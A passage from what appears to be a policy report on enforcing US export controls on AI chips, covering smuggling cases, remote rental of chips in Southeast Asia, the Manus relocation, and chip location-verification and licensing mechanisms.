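|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months | Due February 2026 |
| Supermicro | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months | Due September 2027 |
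| Lui | 2023 | October 2026 | At least 33 months | None |

Prosecutors may need a long investigation to win a conviction, since they have to prove that each defendant knew where the servers were going. But delay does more harm in chip smuggling than in most crimes, because a server that reaches China works from the day someone plugs it in and keeps working after the seller is arrested.

BIS is also small compared with the trade it polices. Its entire budget for fiscal 2025, covering licensing as well as enforcement, was about $191 million. The servers allegedly diverted from Supermicro in three weeks of that year were worth more than twice that. The agency had only one export-control officer for Southeast Asia, where all the routes in these cases ran. The planned increase in officers abroad would help, especially if they stopped announcing their visits. BIS does get help from other agencies,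 and the FBI and a Defense Department investigative service both worked on the Lui case.

The Commerce Department also claims an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export-control cases, and the department published no totals with it, so it is of little use for assessing chip cases.

### What a smuggler stands to lose

The deterrence model from the previous section weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the expected penalty. If the allegations against Lui are true, the model can show whether the penalties in his case are large enough to deter. Lui lived in California, so in the model reach was close to 1 and the cost of moving was zero.

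Prosecutors value the whole trade at more than $300 million and one order at $7.614 million. Hindustan Times reports maximum sentences of 20 years for conspiracy to break the export rules, 20 years for money laundering and 10 years for smuggling.

The other figures are guesses. Suppose the smuggler makes a profit of 10 per cent of the goods' value, and a court takes all of it back, fines him $1 million (the maximum for one export violation) and sends him to prison for eight years. Suppose also that he would pay $2 million to avoid each year in prison.

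| | One order | Whole trade | Whole trade, 20-year sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of goods | $7.6m | $300m | $300m |
| Profit | $0.8m | $30m | $30m |
| Profit confiscated | $0.8m | $30m | $30m |
| Fine | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Prison | $16m | $16m | $40m |
| Total penalty | $17.8m | $47m | $71m |
| Chance of punishment needed to deter | 4% | 64% | 42% |

On these assumptions, a 4 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter someone from a single order. Deterring the whole trade takes a 64 per cent chance, because profit rises with every shipment much faster than the prison term does. Even with a 20-year sentence, it would take a 42 per cent chance. If the profit margin were 2 per cent instead of 10, a 26 per cent chance of an eight-year sentence would deter the whole trade. The results therefore depend heavily on the profit margin, which outsiders do not know.

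The fine could be much larger than $1 million, because money-laundering law allows fines of up to twice the sum laundered. Lui's company allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. But a court can collect only what the defendant still has, and the company presumably spent most of that money on servers.

The penalty would deter a partner abroad much less. If his share of the profit and the penalty were the same but reach were only 0.2, his expected penalty would be at most 0.2 × $47 million, or $9.4 million, even if investigators were certain to identify him. That is less than a third of the profit, so investigators would have to stop the goods instead of relying on the penalty.

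The model also suggests that investigators should value small, early cases. A smuggler deciding on his first order has little to gain and a lot to lose, while one with an established route gains much more by carrying on. Junior staff are even easier to deter. A shipping clerk or compliance officer gets little or none of the profit but could go to prison, so they have good reason to refuse or to report what they see.

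After Lui's arrest, Nvidia told Bloomberg that smuggling is "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", as quoted in Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. The legal claim is true for smugglers who are caught, but whether smuggling loses money depends on how many are caught, and a smuggler operating at Lui's alleged scale could reasonably have expected to profit.

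### Megaspeed and the blacklist that never came

Prosecution can take years, but BIS can blacklist a company faster by adding it to the Entity List, which requires no trial. It did not add Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia, to the list.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible diversion of chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It had announced no charges by the time of the joint statement 17 months later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

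Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months, and that the decision was up to the Commerce Department. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from a partisan conservative site, notes that the joint statement gave no reason for leaving Megaspeed off the list. Investigators sometimes delay public action to avoid alerting suspects, but Megaspeed already knew about the investigation after June 2025. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Commerce paused its own work at the Justice Department's request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

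The delay also made it harder for American authorities to pursue the case abroad. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and later complained that it had received little. Its authorities held the chief executive's passport for eight months while they tried to trace the servers, RedState reports. She left in February 2026, and Singapore has since barred her from returning. Malaysia is now checking whether AI chips imported by Megaspeed's subsidiary there went on to another country.

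The government never tried excluding Megaspeed, so the case is poor evidence that exclusion doesn't work. It does show that an agency can leave a severe penalty unused even when imposing it requires no armed officers. A company watching from Singapore or Bangkok would have learned that suspicion, an inspection and a criminal investigation need not lead to a federal ban, even after two years.

### Who should check the buyer

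American officials and their critics disagree about how much responsibility Nvidia bears for where its chips end up. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told reporters that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the no-sell list. He asked whether the ban had covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. If not, the company could have avoided the ban by ordering under another name. The joint statement did not address either point.

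In November 2026, three Republican House committee chairmen asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a closed briefing about the national security risk, after reports that he had had a relationship with the Megaspeed executive and that American officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry denies this. The attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not yet established whether she was a spy. Huang resigned that day, as Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) recounts, and AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) describes him as newly reinstated on 23 November. Nobody has accused him or Nvidia of smuggling.

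According to Patel's summary, Nvidia says it complies with the export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware once it has left authorised channels. The company also says its work with law enforcement has led to prosecutions. The Supermicro case partly supports Nvidia's point about visibility, because its chips went first to the server maker, then to Company-1, and only then to China. Supermicro dealt directly with Company-1, so it was better placed than Nvidia to ask where the servers were going.

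But the defence is weaker for Megaspeed, which Observer describes as Nvidia's own customer. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed for about a year when Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia may not have known of the investigation before May 2025, in which case it acted within weeks of being asked. Whether Nvidia should have been suspicious sooner depends on what Megaspeed told it about Megaspeed's data centres and customers, which is not public.

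Sellers also have a financial reason not to look too closely, because blocking a large buyer costs them revenue. Company-1 became one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024, and the servers it bought brought in about $2.5 billion. Supermicro's shareholders have sued, accusing the company of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

Congress has pressured a supplier's leaders before. In 1987, the US Senate voted to ban Toshiba's American sales for at least two years after investigators found that a subsidiary of the Japanese company had sold high-tech equipment to the Soviet Union. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors have so far charged individuals, so the manufacturer has lost a founder and some reputation but kept its access to the market. A real threat to that access would give every server maker a reason to back its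 compliance staff against its sales staff, but carrying it out would also punish thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong.

The defendants allegedly gave auditors false leases for data-centre space and fake servers to inspect, so requiring more paperwork would not have helped much. Checks that do not rely on the buyer's honesty, such as location reporting built into the chips, would be harder to evade.

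### How much gets through

Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling, so they give a minimum for the total. Lui's 27 servers cost about $282,000 each, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each held eight chips, as such servers usually do. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted from Supermicro in three weeks would have contained about 14,500 chips. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the number would be about 71,000. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the servers held B200s, which cost more than H100s. But each B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the servers' total computing power may be no lower than if they had all held H100s.

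On the earlier assumptions about training speed, even the lower number of chips, 14,500 H100s, would reach 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, in about 20 days if run as a single cluster. The buyers may have scattered the servers among many data centres, in which case no single developer could have done this.

Estimates of total smuggling start from Chinese demand. In 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese companies were planning data centres for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Because this figure counts planned chips, it may be too high. A developer may exaggerate its plans to win approval from a local government, and a project can fail because the chips never arrive. The figure may also miss some demand, since buyers with something to hide have good reason not to publish their plans.

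Reuters more recently used a similar method to measure money instead of chips. According to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*, it found more than $3 billion in planned and completed facilities that depend on restricted Nvidia processors, based on more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, construction contracts and other documents. The total includes buildings and power supply, so the chips account for only part of it.

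Company-1's alleged purchases, all of them servers, nearly equal Reuters' total on their own, so the documents that journalists can find probably miss a large part of the trade. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 22 per cent of China's AI computing power is meant to cover the whole trade, so it relies on more assumptions. Regulators would most like to know whether smuggling rose or fell after the arrests, but none of these figures is good enough to show that.

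### Whether leaky controls still slow Chinese developers

Defenders of the export rules can point to the smuggling as a sign that the rules still hold Chinese developers back. People would have little reason to pay brokers, forge leases and build thousands of dummy servers to get chips if Chinese ones were as good and plentiful. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

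On this view, the rules raise the price of smuggled chips. Intermediaries charge for the risk of prison, and the buyer gets machines late, in irregular batches and without the manufacturer's support. More arrests push the price up further, even if they never stop the trade. But a higher price matters less to a rich buyer. If Alibaba or the Chinese government wants a cluster badly enough, a premium of 20 or 30 per cent may not deter it, whereas losing a shipment of ten thousand chips would. Seizures therefore probably slow Chinese developers more than prison sentences do.

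The Chinese government argues that the controls have only strengthened its own AI industry. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero, and some of that demand has gone to Chinese chipmakers, who can use the revenue to improve. This is the best argument against the rules because it would still apply if smuggling stopped. However, Chinese developers that can get smuggled Nvidia chips have less need to buy Chinese ones, so poorly enforced controls help Chinese chipmakers less than well-enforced ones would, and also slow Chinese developers less.

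Which effect is larger depends on how soon Chinese firms can make comparable chips in large numbers. If they need many years, denying Chinese developers computing power until then could be worth a lot to the United States, even with smugglers providing a fifth of their supply. But an investigation as long as the one into Supermicro would end at about the time the chips stopped being scarce if Chinese firms need only two or three years.

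## Moving the work abroad: rented data centres and the Manus move to Singapore

A Chinese developer can rent restricted chips in Malaysia or Indonesia and send its data there to train a model, without smuggling the chips into China. Until November 2026, much of the industry thought this was lawful, so developers did not need to hide it with forged leases or dummy servers.

### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

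Under American export law, a seller may need a licence to send a listed chip out of the United States, and a later owner may need one to send it on to another country or hand it to someone else in the same country. A customer who rents the chip over the internet uploads data and code and gets back a trained model. The customer never receives the chip, so the rental does not export it. BIS used to take this view too, and cloud companies had organised their compliance around it for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

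The 2023 chip rule applied according to where a buyer had its headquarters, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the subsidiary could apparently still rent the chips, and the chip rules did not stop the trained model from going to China afterwards. In January 2025, BIS wrote a control on exporting the most advanced closed models, but it never enforced the control and has now removed it.

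### Two rented clusters

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the training data onto the servers and planned to take the finished model home. Their employer had also set up a Malaysian company with local directors, so the data centre's customer was Malaysian on paper.

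The newspaper reported a second case in November 2025. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100, in Indonesia. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, had sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. China could not have imported these chips, but Indosat could buy them and INF Tech could use them as its customer.

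If each server holds eight H100s and the earlier assumptions about training speed hold, the Malaysian cluster would need about four months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the Indonesian one about eight weeks. Neither is large by the standards of the leading American developers, but both are big enough for serious work.

Neither arrangement clearly broke American rules when it began. BIS later read its 2023 rule as applying when a Chinese company takes more than half of a data centre's computing power. INF Tech's deal may have exceeded that share, depending on what else the data centre contained. Under the limit that took effect in November 2026, both arrangements would need a licence. National Law Review lists BIS's performance score for each common chip. By those scores, the Malaysian cluster is about three times over the limit and the Indonesian one about seven times.

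The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies about a quarter of China's AI computing power. If that is right, there must be many more rented clusters than journalists have found.

### The American attempts to stop it

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules like those for banks. American cloud companies would have had to verify who their foreign customers were and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule had still not been finalized when President Biden left office a year later. It would also have missed most of the trade described above, because it covered American cloud companies and not, for example, a Malaysian company running Nvidia chips.

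The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, went much further. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners. Most other countries would have faced a national cap on imports of these chips. A small buyer could have received roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Large cloud companies could have obtained a general authorisation if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule therefore tried to limit the computing power available to rent in places like Malaysia, regardless of who rented it.

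The rule never took effect in practice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* records that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future". The replacement took eighteen months.

The withdrawal also left it unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence to buy chips outright, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the older rules. BIS did not settle the question until 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that a licence was needed, in guidance covered by Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Nobody has said publicly how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that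 the guidance did not require data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

A more basic problem, which Congress has been working on, is that export law does not mention remote use. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add it, defining remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The bill would let BIS require licences for such access when the Commerce Secretary finds that it could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, and it would extend the existing penalties to anyone who provides the access unlawfully. It does not ban anything by itself or set a threshold.

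The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee the next day. It had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and it appears to still be there in December. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, so someone will probably reintroduce it, but the House would have to vote again.

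BIS's November rule doesn't need the bill because it regulates the hardware instead of the rental. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from an American data centre, since chips inside the United States have never been exported. Under this rule alone, a Chinese developer could rent ten thousand chips in Virginia but not a thousand in Johor. The Remote Access Security Act could cover rentals in both places.

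### What the new limits catch

BIS now has two tests for rentals, and an arrangement can pass one and fail the other. A data centre that has 50,000 H100s and rents 2,000 of them to Chinese companies passes the older test, because that is only 4 per cent of its capacity, but it is well above the new limit of about 750. A data centre with 700 H100s that rents them all to one Chinese company is below the new limit but fails the older test.

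Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This limit matches the older test. A large data centre could stay within it and still need a licence.

A developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten operators. BIS adds together data centres that share a workload, even if only a network links them, so it would count all ten as one data centre if a training run were spread over them. If the clusters were separate, the developer could run many small experiments on them but would struggle to train one large model.

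Hiding who the customer is may work better. The rule covers access through intermediaries and expects data centres to ask whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. But the engineers' employer in Malaysia already had a local company to sign the contract. A data centre that wants the business has little reason to investigate such a company closely, although an exporter that cannot get satisfactory answers now risks liability for selling the data centre more chips.

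### Cloud providers as enforcers

Lennart Heim and co-authors argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that regulators should make more use of the companies that provide computing power. A provider knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long. It can often recognise a large training run from that information without reading the customer's data or code. They proposed four roles for providers, which exist in law only in part:

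| Role | What the provider would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect its machines, and the models on them, from theft and misuse | General cybersecurity law applies in the EU and elsewhere. The American authorisation scheme for trusted data centres ended with the Diffusion Rule. |
| Record keeping | Record who its customers are and how much they use | Chip exporters must be able to show BIS a foreign data centre's customer checks. |
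| Verifying | Check what customers say about themselves and their work | The American rule requires checks on ownership, but no general law makes providers check the size of a training run. |
| Enforcing | Refuse or cut off customers who break the rules | Foreign data centres need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the limit. No law tells them to stop a run that exceeds a compute cap. |

The existing duties thus mostly concern who the customer is. A compute cap would require providers to monitor what customers do, including customers from their own country.

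Rented chips are much easier for a regulator to control than smuggled ones, because the provider can end a customer's access in minutes, even during a training run, without a raid or an arrest. The regulator only has to control the provider, which has a fixed address and wants to buy more chips. This is the best argument for licensing some Chinese rentals instead of banning them all, since a regulator can later cut off a developer that rents openly but not one that buys from smugglers.

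The method fails if the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and asking it to report and stop its own training runs would give it the same conflict of interest that Supermicro's sales staff had.

### A company that moved itself

A developer that rents data centres abroad moves its computing work but stays at home. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision), relocated instead. Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao founded it in China and moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it had bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

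Founders and investors called this kind of move "Singapore-washing". They hoped that a company with Chinese origins and a Singapore address could take American money without interference from Beijing or Washington. The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover* (2026) notes that when Meta announced its purchase of Manus, it was unclear whether Beijing would claim authority over a deal that technically took place outside China.

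Beijing investigated whether Meta's purchase of Manus had broken Chinese laws on export controls and technology transfer, and on 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal (Small, 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*). By then Meta had paid the investors, and Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices.

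Meta nevertheless obeyed China's order to reverse the deal. From the beginning of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, then planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Manus as saying it had to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world", and adds that some users might lose their data.

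### What the home state still holds

China undid a sale between a Singaporean company and an American one, even though it had no power to send officials into either. It could do this because the people and companies involved still needed things from China.

Beijing based its legal argument on the technology, which Manus's engineers had developed in China. A country can require permission to export technology developed on its territory even if the company that owns it has since left. Permits also mattered for Manus's future, because the founders considered turning it into a Chinese joint venture and then listing it in Hong Kong, which they could hardly do against Beijing's wishes.

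Investors were another source of pressure. Tencent does most of its business in China and has strong reason to avoid a quarrel with the government over one start-up. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but companies there that advertise on them to reach foreign customers brought in about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. That would have been a good reason not to test whether the order was enforceable, though how much it influenced Meta is not public.

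Founders who emigrate still have personal ties to China. Chinese law allows the authorities to stop people from leaving the country during an investigation, so these founders risk being unable to leave each time they visit. Their parents and other relatives usually stay behind, and founders may worry about them even if the government makes no threats.

In the deterrence model used earlier, the regulator's reach falls when an offender moves abroad. The Manus case suggests that it falls slowly for people who left recently, and more slowly still if they want to sell their company to a buyer with interests in the country they left. It should fall further as founders change citizenship, replace their investors and move their families abroad.

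The order also could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned from months of working with Manus's technology, much of which they had integrated into Meta's systems. Beijing reversed the change of owner, but it is unclear whether it reversed the move to Singapore. It seems to have been more interested in deterring other companies. It barred major firms such as ByteDance and Moonshot AI from taking American capital without approval, and made it harder for Chinese companies based offshore to list in Hong Kong.

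Manus was also unusually easy to move. Its product ran largely on models trained by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude, so the founders had to move some engineers and the company's legal headquarters, but not a large cluster of chips.

The American rental rule also has trouble with such companies, because it applies to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, and a company that has truly moved to Singapore has neither. BIS says it wrote the ownership checks to stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the rule. The checks should identify a Singapore office that takes orders from Shanghai, but they would do little about founders who have really left. Perhaps they shouldn't, since the United States gains if talented Chinese engineers move to a friendly country.

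### Whether customers will go to other suppliers

Cloud and chip companies object that strict rules will send customers to suppliers outside American control. A Malaysian data centre operator that has to tell an American agency who owns its tenants might buy from Huawei instead, which would give Huawei more money to improve its chips. The Trump administration made a similar argument when it dropped the Diffusion Rule in 2025, saying the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class.

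The November rule partly answers this objection because it applies to the chip, whichever company operates it. A customer who leaves Amazon for a Malaysian or French cloud company does not escape the rule if the new provider also uses Nvidia hardware. The customer would need a provider with non-American chips, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei chips could also violate American export controls. Chinese developers already pay to use Nvidia chips in other countries, which suggests they prefer them to the alternatives.

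This reply depends on Nvidia's lead. If Huawei could supply good chips in large numbers, a Malaysian data centre might accept the legal risk, and the rule would then mostly cost American companies sales. The objection is therefore weak as a prediction for the next year or two but considerably stronger over ten years. The rule also hurts countries that have nothing to do with China. Holland & Knight points out that it immediately disrupts chip designers in Israel, because they cannot qualify for one of its categories of trusted designer.

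### Where a developer can go

A developer looking for a refuge needs electricity, chips and staff, and a government that will leave it alone.

An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. The Malaysian and Indonesian clusters would each have needed only a few megawatts, which an existing data centre can supply. The leading developers use hundreds of megawatts, and connecting a new site of that size to the grid can take years. Singapore is short of land and power and paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, which is one reason so many were built across the border in Malaysia. Bitcoin miners have moved more easily because their machines can work separately wherever power is cheap.

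Staffing is the easiest part of moving work abroad for a company that rents a data centre there, since it can have its staff work remotely or send a few engineers. A company that relocates completely has to persuade its researchers to emigrate, and rivals that stay behind will try to hire those who refuse.

A company can move its headquarters more easily than its chips. If an American developer tried to escape a future American compute cap by moving to Malaysia, shipping its chips there would be an export. Once its headquarters were in Kuala Lumpur, the developer would lose the November rule's exemption for American-owned recipients and need a licence for its own chips. Existing export law would thus help the government enforce a cap, even though nobody designed it for that purpose.

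The same law would do little if the developer moved to France or Japan, because advanced chips can generally go to close American allies without a licence. For an American cap to work, those allies would have to adopt a similar one, or at least turn away companies fleeing it.

Most other host governments have more to lose than to gain by sheltering a developer that moves to escape the rules. Malaysia wants data centres, but it also wants American chips and access to the American market. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Inspectors could then compare the two figures and notice, for example, a data centre that had imported ten thousand chips but was using too little power to run them.

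China could offer a developer plenty of electricity, skilled engineers and protection from American officials. But it is short of advanced chips, so its own developers have been renting them in Malaysia.

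## Chips that report their location

Location verification uses technical means to check where a chip is after its sale. The method closest to practical use times a message between the chip and a computer whose position is known. Smugglers have allegedly fooled auditors with forged leases and dummy servers, but they would find it harder to fake a signal's travel time.

### How delay limits distance

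A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

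greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it has at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about two-thirds as fast in optical fibre, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal travels by fibre all the way. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take indirect routes and the equipment along them adds delay.

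Each server narrows the chip's location to a circle on the map, and with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

For export rules, a rough location is often good enough. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 1,500 km away, which rules out the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. But both Johor and Jakarta are within that range, so the reply does not show which country the chip is in. A server in Hanoi, only about 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1 millisecond to rule out China.

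Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the timing part of this on rented chips. They used a public network of measuring devices as landmarks and identified each chip by small quirks in its memory speed instead of a secret key. For one Nvidia B200, 169 devices got a response. After the researchers discarded one impossible reading, the rest placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre its provider claimed and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 km of it.

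An earlier measurement of a machine in Sofia was much less precise. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the data were as consistent with Reykjavik as with Sofia. The method therefore needs landmark servers close to where chips are supposed to be.

Such a network would be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), gives a higher estimate of up to $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 44 AI servers at the price in Greg Lui's indictment.

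### What a reply proves

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark server, because the owner can't make the round trip shorter than the distance allows. A slow reply proves very little, since the network may be congested or the owner may have added delay. A workable rule would therefore require owners to show that their chips are near a permitted site, instead of requiring the regulator to show that the chips are in China.

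A chip that stops responding is even harder to interpret, because it may be broken, switched off, in storage or smuggled to China. A regulator can compare the number of silent chips with the usual failure rate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to faults. If 500 stopped responding, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

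The check also provides no information about a chip until someone installs and connects it, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. The servers allegedly diverted through Company-1 might never have sent a reply from Southeast Asia. A regulator would notice the missing replies only if it had a register of every chip sold and its expected location. The IAPS report also recommends such a register.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the chip's signing key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could report a false location. This is why *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based timing as feasible in the near term but strongly tamper-resistant hardware as still needing research.

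A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The cluster that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would have passed every location check, because the chips were exactly where the seller had sent them.

In the deterrence model used earlier, location reporting raises the chance of detection but doesn't change reach. If a suspect is in a country that won't extradite him, learning sooner that the chips are gone doesn't make him easier to punish. Location reporting would still help BIS, which has few officers abroad and has to choose which data centres to visit. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the checks as an early signal that could make investigations faster and better targeted.

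### Reporting, licensing and shutdown

People often discuss location reporting together with two other functions a chip could have, offline licensing and remote shutdown. A chip with offline licensing will not run unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Remote shutdown lets someone turn the chip off by sending a command. Location reporting gives the regulator information, while licensing and shutdown can force an unwilling owner to comply.

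| Function | What it does | If the chip is offline | Can it stop an unwilling owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip answers a timed challenge | The regulator gets no reply | No |
| Offline licensing | The chip halts when its permission runs out | The chip still halts | Yes, unless the owner defeats the lock |
| Remote shutdown | A command turns the chip off | The command never arrives | Only while the chip is connected |

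*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains how licensing could work. The chip generates a random number, and its owner passes the number to an authoriser, such as a government agency. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and the chip halts when it runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

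Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. With licensing, the regulator only has to stop issuing licences and does not need to reach the chip.

Licensed chips could let regulators enforce a compute cap with less force. The owner of a licensed chip depends on the authoriser long after the sale, so the regulator could stop a training run without sending anyone to the data centre.

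Suppose each licence allowed a chip 10^21 FLOP. On the earlier assumptions, an H100 would use that up in about 29 days, and ten thousand of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in total. The regulator could stop the cluster at that point by refusing to renew the licences. Smaller licences would stop it sooner but leave honest customers more exposed to licensing delays. The allowance alone would not show whether the chips had worked on one large training run or on thousands of small jobs.

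Licensing would also make smuggling less profitable. If one of the $282,000 servers in Lui's indictment would normally work for five years but stops after one month, the buyer gets about $4,700 worth of use from it. Few people would pay a smuggler's premium for that. The regulator would still have to know which chips had been diverted before it could refuse to renew their licences, so licensing works better with location reports.

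Petrie's first version, from 2024, would add the lock through an update to firmware, the basic software that controls a device. He thought existing chips could support it within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appeared to have. The lock's weakness was physical tampering, though an attacker might need expensive equipment and could struggle to repeat the work on thousands of chips.

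The 2025 version spreads up to 10,000 small locks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie calculates that the locks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. He designed them mainly to defeat a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and considers a government that has physical possession of the chips a harder case. The locks exist only as a design, and no manufacturer appears to have sold an AI chip that needs renewable licences. Location reporting is further along, as engineers have built a rudimentary prototype on H100s and Nvidia now has a product.

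### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia announced its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that customers install on their own servers. The program sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service but cannot change how the chips run. It works with Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Only the two newer generations get a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine.

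Nvidia's location-reporting software was optional for most customers at first. In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

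On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. These companies will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia did not disclose a starting date or any penalties for refusing.

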